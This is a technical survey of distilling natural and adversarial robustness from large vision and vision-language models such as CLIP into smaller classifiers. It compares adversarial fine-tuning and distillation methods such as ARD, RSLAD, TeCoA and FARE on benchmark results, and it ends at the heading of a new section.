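# Distilling robustness from large pretrained and vision-language models into smaller ones

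## Two kinds of robustness and how a teacher passes them on

An image classifier is robust if it stays accurate on images unlike those in its training set. Some of these images are merely unfamiliar, such as a pencil sketch of a dog when the training set held only photographs. Others are adversarial, meaning that someone has slightly changed the pixels to make the classifier fail. The most robust models tend to be large, but a phone or a car can often run only a small one.

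Knowledge distillation is one way around this. A large trained model, the teacher, produces outputs for a set of images, and another model, the student, usually smaller, learns to reproduce them. Researchers first used the technique to pass on accuracy and have since tried to pass on robustness too. The teacher is now often a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data for reuse on many tasks. For images, the usual choice is CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model (one that relates images to text).

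The link between size and robustness is clearest under adversarial training, the standard defence against hostile images, in which a model trains on attacked images. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, noted that this defence favours big models and does much less for small ones. Newer figures agree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, the standard photographic benchmark with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training images. Under the same attack, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters keeps 42.2% accuracy, a ViT-B/16 with 86.6 million keeps 49.7%, and a Swin-L with 196.5 million keeps 62.3%. (The ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, so size is not the whole difference.)

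The pattern is looser on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) lists fifteen public robust models. Robustness ranges from 55.5% for the smallest, with 11 million parameters, to 73.7% for the largest, with 366 million. But a 36-million-parameter model reaches 67.7%, while a 185-million-parameter one reaches only 57.7%, so the training recipe matters a lot.

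Without adversarial training, size gives no protection against a determined attacker. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports that attacks on three undefended versions of the vision model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, reduced all their image-retrieval scores to below 1.6%. Size seems to help with milder disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) found across 36 vision models that errors caused by random noise, masks, corruptions and style changes fell by an average of 13.4% with a tenfold increase in model size.

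### Unfamiliar images: natural distribution shift

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, drew a useful line. A distribution shift is natural if the test images are unmodified and differ from the training images in style, source or context, with no attacker involved. It is synthetic if someone altered existing images to make the test. Five variants of ImageNet recur in this literature:

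| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered much as the original test set was |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet images with added noise, blur, simulated weather or compression damage |

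The sizes come from *Prompting without Panic* (2025), a paper on calibrating vision-language models. ImageNet-C is synthetic by the definition above, though it often appears alongside the others. Papers also differ in how they classify the other sets. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) groups ImageNet-Sketch with the synthetic sets and treats ImageNet-V2 as coming from the same distribution as ImageNet. An average "under distribution shift" therefore depends on which sets it includes.

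Raw accuracy on these sets can mislead, because a model that is better on ordinary ImageNet is usually better on the variants as well. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted images and yet loses 14 points to the first model's 5. Their remedy is a quantity they call effective robustness:

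$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models predicts for an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A distilled student can gain several points on ImageNet-V2 while $\rho$ stays at zero, which means the teacher has made it more accurate but no more robust.

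Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 2020 and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, including adversarial ones, mostly failed to carry over to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data did improve robustness to natural shifts in several cases, which is the main reason to expect foundation models to be useful teachers. The results are also a reason to consider the two kinds of robustness separately, since a method that passes on one may not improve the other.

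### Hostile images: adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$ that the model misclassifies, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is a small change. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets each colour channel of a pixel change by up to eight steps.

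The basic way to find such a change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random $\delta$ within the limit and repeats the step

$$\delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\, L\big(f(x+\delta^{k}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the correct label $y$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection then pulls back any value that has strayed beyond $\varepsilon$. Ten steps are common in training and twenty or more in testing.

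AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks, including modified versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report accuracy about one point higher under their 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack. The gap was wider for the best ResNet-18 student of Zi and colleagues, which scored 54.2% under a 20-step PGD and 51.5% under AutoAttack. A two-point lead under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust than another.

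Robust accuracy also means little unless the perturbation radius is given. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this field, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Work on CLIP often uses a smaller radius. For example, *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses 1/255 in its opening test. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 60.6% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under PGD falls from 45.3% at 1/255 to 31.5% at 2/255 and 13.2% at 4/255.

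Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximisation runs PGD against the current model, and the outer minimisation updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the images that PGD found. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each update takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 model of 2024 trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. A model like this is a conventional robust teacher, meaning that it became robust by training on the task's own dataset and generated images in the same style, with no web-scale pretraining.

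Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% on clean images. The clean accuracy of the 30 robust ImageNet models is on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same architecture. Any claim that a student has become more robust therefore needs to report both its accuracy under attack and its clean accuracy.

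### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder $F$ and a text encoder $G$, which turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In each batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. $N$ was 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 mismatched captions.

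The trained model can score how well any text fits any image, and this is enough to make a classifier. One writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and encodes it as a vector $w_c$. The probability of class $c$ for image $x$ is then

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(F(x), w_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(F(x), w_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities separate. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) multiplies the cosines by 100, which is equivalent to $\tau = 0.01$. At that setting, two classes whose cosines differ by only 0.03 differ in probability by a factor of about 20. The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it involves no training on the target dataset. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way in 2021, matching the original ResNet-50,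 which had trained on all the labelled images. Radford and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to natural shift than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

The class vectors $w_c$ do not depend on the image, so one can compute them once and store them. CLIP then works as an image encoder with a linear classifier on top. It returns a probability vector over whatever classes the student has to learn, which is all that distillation requires from a teacher. However, CLIP's pretraining gives it no protection against an attacker who can compute its gradients, so researchers who want an adversarially robust CLIP fine-tune it on adversarial examples.

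### The distillation loss

A hard label names the correct class and nothing else. A soft label is the teacher's whole probability vector. Ordinary distillation trains the student $S$ on both, with $T$ as the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + \alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^{t}(x)\,\|\,S^{t}(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

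The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two vectors are equal and grows as they differ more. The weight $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence relative to the label's. A temperature $t$ divides both models' raw scores before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities, and the factor $t^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that result. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a loss of this form for natural shift, with CLIP as $T$. Natural shift involves no attacker, so the student can simply match the teacher on clean or augmented images.

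The same loss is unreliable for adversarial robustness, because a student can learn to agree with a robust teacher on clean images without becoming robust to small changes in their pixels. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices, as the student. With an ordinary teacher, the student's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 0%. With a robust ResNet-18 teacher that scored 44.5% under attack, the student reached 38.2%, but with a stronger robust teacher that scored 56.6%, it reached only 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher that scored 28.4% produced a student that scored 1.3%.

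### Clean target or perturbed target

Adversarial distillation closes this gap by attacking the student during training and teaching it to match the teacher's output when it sees the attacked image $x'$. The teacher's output can come from the clean image $x$, which gives the loss $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$, or from the attacked image, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\,\|\,S(x'))$.

The method of Goldblum and colleagues, known as ARD, uses the clean target:

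$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + \alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^{t}(x)\,\|\,S^{t}(x')\big)$$

PGD finds $x'$ by maximising the student's cross-entropy on the hard label. RSLAD, from Zi and colleagues, keeps the clean target and removes the hard label everywhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSLAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

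RSLAD also changes the attack, choosing the $x'$ that maximises $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with adversarial training and no teacher, 49.2% with ARD and 51.5% with RSLAD. The teacher reached 53.1%. TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on $x$ and $x'$, also reached 49.2% without a teacher, so ARD's advantage depends on the baseline.

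A small example shows what these losses do. Take three classes, of which the first is correct. The teacher gives $T(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ on the clean image, and the student gives $S(x') = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ on the attacked one, so the attack has worked. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.21$$

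The cross-entropy on the hard label is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The two figures can be compared because cross-entropy on a hard label equals the KL divergence from the vector $(1, 0, 0)$.

The corrections differ in direction as well as size. For both losses (at $t = 1$), the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores is the student's vector minus the target. With the hard label, this is $(-0.6, 0.5, 0.1)$, so training raises the first class, lowers the other two, and continues until the first class has all the probability. With the soft label, it is $(-0.3, 0.3, 0)$, so training shifts probability from the second class to the first, leaves the third unchanged, and stops when the first reaches 0.7.

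So the soft label contains a ranking of the wrong classes and a level of confidence, both of which the hard label lacks. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a larger benefit when classes resemble one another. With a robust teacher of the same size, a ResNet-18 improved from 47.0% to 47.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 19.7% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100, which has many similar classes.

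The benefit of soft labels depends on where they come from, though. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with three kinds of soft label. Labels from a robust teacher gave 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.9% for hard labels smoothed by a fixed formula, with no teacher, and 42.9% for labels from a non-robust teacher.

The teacher can instead process the attacked image. If it outputs $T(x') = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the loss in the example drops from 0.21 to 0.09, and the student has a less demanding target that accounts for the image being harder to classify. But if the attack also fools the teacher, so that it outputs $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$, the loss is only about 0.02, and training barely corrects the student even though it is wrong. The quality of the perturbed target therefore depends on how well the teacher withstands attacks aimed at the student.

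The clean target avoids this danger, and even a non-robust teacher can supply it. Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 as teacher, and the MobileNetV2 student reached 44.6% accuracy under PGD. A robust ResNet-18 teacher raised this to 50.2%, while adversarial training with no teacher gave 46.9%. So most of the student's robustness came from the attacks in its own training loop, and the robust teacher added about three points over the no-teacher baseline. A robust student is therefore poor evidence of transfer unless it is compared with such a baseline.

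Researchers disagree about which target is better. Goldblum and colleagues tried $T(x')$ in ARD and report that both clean and robust accuracy fell. They also note that it takes more compute, because the teacher's outputs on clean images can be stored in advance, whereas $x'$ changes at every step and needs a fresh pass through the large model. Maroto and colleagues favor $T(x')$. They argue that the student should match the teacher in the region where attacks occur, and that mixing in some of the hard label can correct the teacher's mistakes there. Their loss is $\mathrm{CE}(\alpha T(x') + (1-\alpha)y,\; S(x'))$.

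Lee and Chung later compared methods using one well-suited teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. AdaAD, a 2023 method that uses $T(x')$ both in the loss and in the search for $x'$, reached 52.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. RSLAD reached 50.6%, the method of Maroto and colleagues 49.0% and ARD 48.8%. The methods that use the perturbed target ranked first and third, but the methods also differ in how they attack the student, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of the target. The choice of teacher probably matters more, since Lee and Chung found that stronger robust teachers can produce weaker students.

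(The order inside the KL term also varies from paper to paper. Fu and colleagues define theirs with the student first, which would turn the 0.21 above into 0.23.)

### What counts as a small student

"Small" covers a wide range in this literature, and some students are larger than other studies' teachers.

| Model | Parameters | Used as |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | student |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | student, sometimes teacher |
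| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | teacher |
| ViT-B image encoder | about 86 million | student |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, both encoders | about 150 million | student |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | teacher |

The figure for CLIP ViT-B/32 is the sum of the parameters in a ViT-B image encoder and the 63 million in CLIP's base text encoder. A user with a fixed list of classes can drop the text encoder after storing the class vectors, but the image encoder alone is nearly eight times the size of a ResNet-18.

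The savings differ just as much. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2 student has about 5% of the parameters of its WideResNet-34-10 teacher and needs about 1.4% of the arithmetic per image. Zhou and colleagues distil CLIP into a ResNet-34 that is 13.7 times smaller. When Fu and colleagues distil a CLIP ViT-B/16 into a CLIP ViT-B/32, the parameter count hardly changes, and neither does the memory needed for the weights. The student still runs faster because its patches are 32 pixels a side instead of 16, which leaves it a quarter as many to process.

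## Making CLIP robust enough to teach

Ordinary CLIP classifies almost no attacked images correctly. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the ViT-B/32 version zero-shot on 13 classification datasets. Its average accuracy was 64.1% on clean images, 0.3% at an attack radius of 1/255 and 0.0% at 2/255. The larger ViT-L/14 averaged 73.1% on clean images and also fell to 0.0% at 2/255.

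Some papers report higher figures for undefended CLIP, usually because their attack was weaker. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced ViT-B/32 to 0.0% accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. *TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues) reports 31.4% for the same model and dataset under PGD at 8/255. A radius of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 1/255 does and more, so the PGD attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. The robust accuracies that *TIMA* reports for other models are probably too high as well.

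Some researchers use ordinary CLIP as a robustness teacher anyway, but it is more common to fine-tune the image encoder adversarially first. This takes much less compute than pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The three best-known methods differ in what the vector of an attacked image has to match.

### TeCoA: match the class text

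TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns CLIP into a zero-shot classifier for one labelled dataset and then trains that classifier adversarially. The text encoder stays frozen, so the class vectors $w_c$ do not change. With $F$ as the image encoder being trained and $y$ as the correct class, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(F(x'), w_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(\cos(F(x'), w_c)/\tau\big)}$$

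This is standard adversarial training, with CLIP's text vectors as the last layer. Each weight update turns the vector of $x'$ towards $w_y$ and away from the other class vectors.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the loss. It uses only the class names of the fine-tuning dataset, so fine-tuning can distort the encoder's vectors for images of other things. It also relies on cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length, so fine-tuning can change the lengths arbitrarily. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it matters for systems such as LLaVA, which passes CLIP's raw image vectors to a language model.

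### PMG-AFT: stay close to the original model

PMG-AFT, from Wang and colleagues in 2024, adds two penalties to TeCoA. If $P$ is the class distribution from the encoder being trained and $P_0$ the one from a frozen copy of the original CLIP, then the loss, in the form that Xing and colleagues use, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P_0(x')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

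The first penalty keeps the new model close to the original, and the second, much like TRADES, makes the new model's outputs match on attacked and clean images.

The first penalty is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the original, non-robust model and the target is its output on the perturbed image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so an attack that fools one also fools the other and makes the target wrong. As the weights move apart, an attack aimed at the new model should fool the original less often. Until then, the hard label in the TeCoA term can correct the target.

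### FARE: match the original clean vector

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\| F(x') - F_0(x) \big\|_2^2$$

$F_0$ is the frozen original image encoder. PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from $F_0$'s vector for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance.

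This is effectively adversarial distillation. The original CLIP is the teacher and supplies a target computed from the clean image, while the student receives the attacked image. The loss has the same structure as the $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$ term in ARD and RSLAD, but it compares whole vectors instead of class probabilities. The student is the same size as the teacher and starts from its weights. It gets its knowledge of images from the teacher and all its robustness from the attacks in the training loop.

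Matching vectors also preserves zero-shot classification for any list of classes. For a text vector $w$, the change in cosine similarity is the inner product of $w/\|w\|$ with the difference between the two normalised image vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\big|\cos(F(x), w) - \cos(F_0(x), w)\big| \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|F_0(x)\|},\, \frac{2}{\|F(x)\|}\right)\big\|F(x) - F_0(x)\big\|$$

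The bound holds for every $w$, including text that the fine-tuning never used, but it is loose. Even a cosine shift of 0.03 matters at CLIP's usual temperature, and the bound rules out a shift that large only if the distance between the new vector and the original is within about 1.5% of the original's length. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect FARE to preserve accuracy, but how much it preserves has to be measured.

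As intended, FARE keeps image vectors closer to the original CLIP's than TeCoA does. On clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original vector was 293 for a TeCoA model trained at 4/255 and 48 for the matching FARE model. Under attack at 4/255, the distance was 335 for TeCoA and 82 for FARE, compared with 904 for the original CLIP.

### What each method gains and loses

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE versions of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet and the 13 other datasets, using two of AutoAttack's attacks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

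| Method | Training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

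TeCoA does much better on ImageNet, where it trained on the labels. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy and is similarly robust. Training with a larger radius lowers both methods' clean accuracy on those datasets by about six points and improves robustness most at an attack radius of 4/255.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column is an artefact of one of the 13 datasets, PCAM. PCAM has only two classes, and the FARE model scores 50% on it whether the images are clean or attacked, as would a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE still leads at 2/255 when PCAM is excluded.

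FARE looks worse with a smaller model and a weaker training attack. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at a radius of 1/255 with only two PGD steps, then tested it on 14 other datasets. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, PMG-AFT reached 33.9%, TeCoA 32.2% and FARE 21.0%. On clean images, FARE scored 59.5%, PMG-AFT 54.3% and TeCoA 51.4%, compared with 62.0% for the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps at the same radius and found that TeCoA and FARE both reached about 38%. The two papers also differ in learning rate and test sets, but FARE may well need a stronger training attack than TeCoA.

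The fine-tuning dataset matters just as much. Many papers use Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, because it takes less compute. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same methods on both datasets with ViT-B/32 and a radius of 1/255. The averages cover 15 datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning, and the attack is 100-step PGD.

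| Method | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 53.6 | 31.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| FARE | 58.7 | 17.9 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

The models trained for ten epochs on Tiny ImageNet and one on ImageNet, so the comparison is rough. The two methods that use labels still lose far more clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, the narrower dataset, while FARE loses robustness instead.

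Results for the same method also vary between laboratories. After fine-tuning with PMG-AFT on Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report 28.8% clean accuracy on Food101, a dataset of dishes, and Ma and colleagues report 53.5%. Both groups used ViT-B/32, ten epochs and a two-step attack at 1/255. So when researchers retrain a rival method themselves and beat it by two or three points, the lead is weak evidence that their own method is better.

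### The gap between large and small CLIP models

Schlarmann and colleagues applied FARE to two sizes of CLIP, both on ImageNet at 4/255. Under attack at 2/255, the ViT-L/14 averaged 45.9% accuracy and the ViT-B/32 averaged 33.7%. At 4/255, they averaged 32.4% and 21.9%. The larger model also lost less clean accuracy, dropping 12 points, from 73.1% to 61.1%, while the smaller one dropped 15.5 points, from 64.1% to 48.6%.

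TeCoA shows a similar gap. The ViT-B/32 that Mao and colleagues released averages 27.1% at 2/255, compared with 43.6% for the best TeCoA ViT-L/14 in the table above. But the small model was trained at 1/255 and the large one at 2/255, so some of the difference may come from the training radius.

Parameter count may not explain the whole gap either, because ViT-L/14 also cuts the image into 256 patches, while ViT-B/32 cuts it into 49. Xing and colleagues' results allow a rough check of how much this matters. They used their own method to train ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ mainly in patch size, on 100,000 captioned images. ViT-B/16 scored 33.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, against 31.8% for ViT-B/32, and was 2.4 points better on clean images. Smaller patches help, but probably account for only a small part of the 12-point gap.

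This gap is the reason to distill from a large robust CLIP instead of fine-tuning a small one directly. Researchers have used a TeCoA ViT-L/14 to teach a ViT-B/32, and *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) labels its robust teacher as a PMG-trained ViT-L/14.

### Richer text and objectives closer to pretraining

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to recover the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, or to gain robustness that transfers better to new datasets. One approach changes the text, because Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on a short template such as "a photo of a dog" do not always work against a fuller description. In a test on six animal classes, every attack lowered the image's similarity to the template, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to descriptions written by a language model.

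Their method, SAFT, uses such descriptions during training. A language model generates descriptions of what each class looks like, and SAFT keeps the five whose text vectors are closest to that of the class name, which removes most invented details. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity to all five, and the weight update raises that similarity. On Tiny ImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the 2024 method whose loss it builds on.

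Several results cast doubt on the size of this gain. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2. Robust accuracy also varies erratically with the number of descriptions. Averaged over four datasets, it is 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. These swings are larger than the lead. On ImageNet, the best SAFT variant reaches 31.7% robust accuracy, about a point below PMG-AFT, although it keeps nearly nine points more clean accuracy.

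TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to attend to the image regions that match the class text, is also an unreliable foundation. When Xing and colleagues retrained it on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A gap that large usually means that training has made the model's gradients uninformative without making the model robust. However, Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% under AutoAttack for a TGA-ZSR model trained on Tiny ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.07% result.

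Xing and colleagues drop the classes altogether rather than changing their text. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. It uses a million captioned images from the web and perturbs all the images in each batch of 256 jointly to maximise CLIP's contrastive loss. It then trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to its own caption. Two sets of penalties limit how much the encoder changes, one on the kind of distributions that PMG-AFT constrains and one on the image vectors.

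With both, AdvFLYP averaged 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 55.8% on clean images, compared with 33.9% and 54.3% for PMG-AFT. At 4/255, AdvFLYP's accuracy under attack was only 4.0%, so it is robust only to very small perturbations.

Control runs show that most of the gain comes from pairing each image with its own description. Using the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class templates gave 31.2% robust accuracy, a point below TeCoA. With captions written by a vision-language model for every ImageNet image, and both penalties in place, robust accuracy rose to 36.9%. Adding the same penalties to TeCoA gave only 33.9%. Switching from ImageNet to web images added less than a point.

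The evidence on changing the text side of CLIP is mixed. When Xing and colleagues also trained the text encoder, robust accuracy fell to 33.9% and clean accuracy to 53.8%. Ma and colleagues had better results with TIMA, which adjusts the class vectors under a constraint. It pushes the vectors apart, so an attack has to move an image further, while a KL penalty keeps predictions on clean images close to those from the original text. It also enforces a wider margin between classes with similar descriptions.

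On Tiny ImageNet, TIMA averaged 59.3% clean accuracy and 32.7% under PGD at 1/255, compared with 53.8% and 28.0% for TeCoA. LAAT, an earlier method that spreads the text vectors without such a constraint, reached only 47.8% clean accuracy. The TIMA averages include the fine-tuning dataset. TIMA's most striking result, 21.7% at 8/255 compared with TeCoA's 8.4%, was measured under the same weak attack that left undefended CLIP with 31.4% accuracy on STL-10.

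None of this protects CLIP against an attacker who changes the text. That hardly matters for a teacher with a fixed list of classes, because the attacker controls only the image.

### Does adversarial fine-tuning dull the encoder?

The main objection to these methods is that they make the encoder robust by making it less sensitive and less expressive. Training pushes the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and an encoder that does so can no longer respond to faint detail. On 256 ImageNet images, Xing and colleagues found that an attack turned the original CLIP's vectors by an average of 34 degrees, but those of their two fine-tuned models by only six or seven. They also argue that TeCoA does further damage by pulling many different images of a class towards a single sentence.

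The losses are largest where one would expect if the robust encoders had lost fine detail. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests of ViT-L/14, FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy by only three points on STL-10, whose classes are easy to tell apart. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE. LLaVA also described images less well with the robust encoders and more often reported objects that were not there. Its score on a test for such errors dropped from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

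Defenders can answer that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on narrow labelled data and would occur without any attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean Tiny ImageNet images left CLIP with 47.1% accuracy on Food101, where Xing and colleagues measured 83.8% for the original model. Adding attacks during training, as TeCoA does, lowered accuracy further to 33.6%. FARE, which trained on attacked versions of the same images but without labels, kept 70.0%. On Food101, the labels seem to have lowered accuracy more than the attacks did.

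But this cannot be the whole explanation. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean web images with captions, its average accuracy stayed at 62.1%. When they fine-tuned it on attacked web images, accuracy fell to between 54% and 56%, even though the data resembled CLIP's own pretraining data. Adversarial training itself therefore seems to lower accuracy by roughly six to eight points.

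Training at a smaller radius sacrifices less accuracy. At 1/255, with ten attack steps, FARE lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy from 64.1% to 60.5%. The model still reached 38.0% under attack at that radius, though only 2.9% at 4/255. How much the remaining loss matters depends on the student's task. A student that will only classify ImageNet images needs a teacher that is good at those 1,000 classes, and the TeCoA ViT-L/14 trained at 2/255 is more accurate on them than the original CLIP. However, that teacher's average accuracy is 13 points lower than the original's, which matters if the student is meant to handle arbitrary classes.

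## CLIP as teacher for ImageNet classifiers under natural shift

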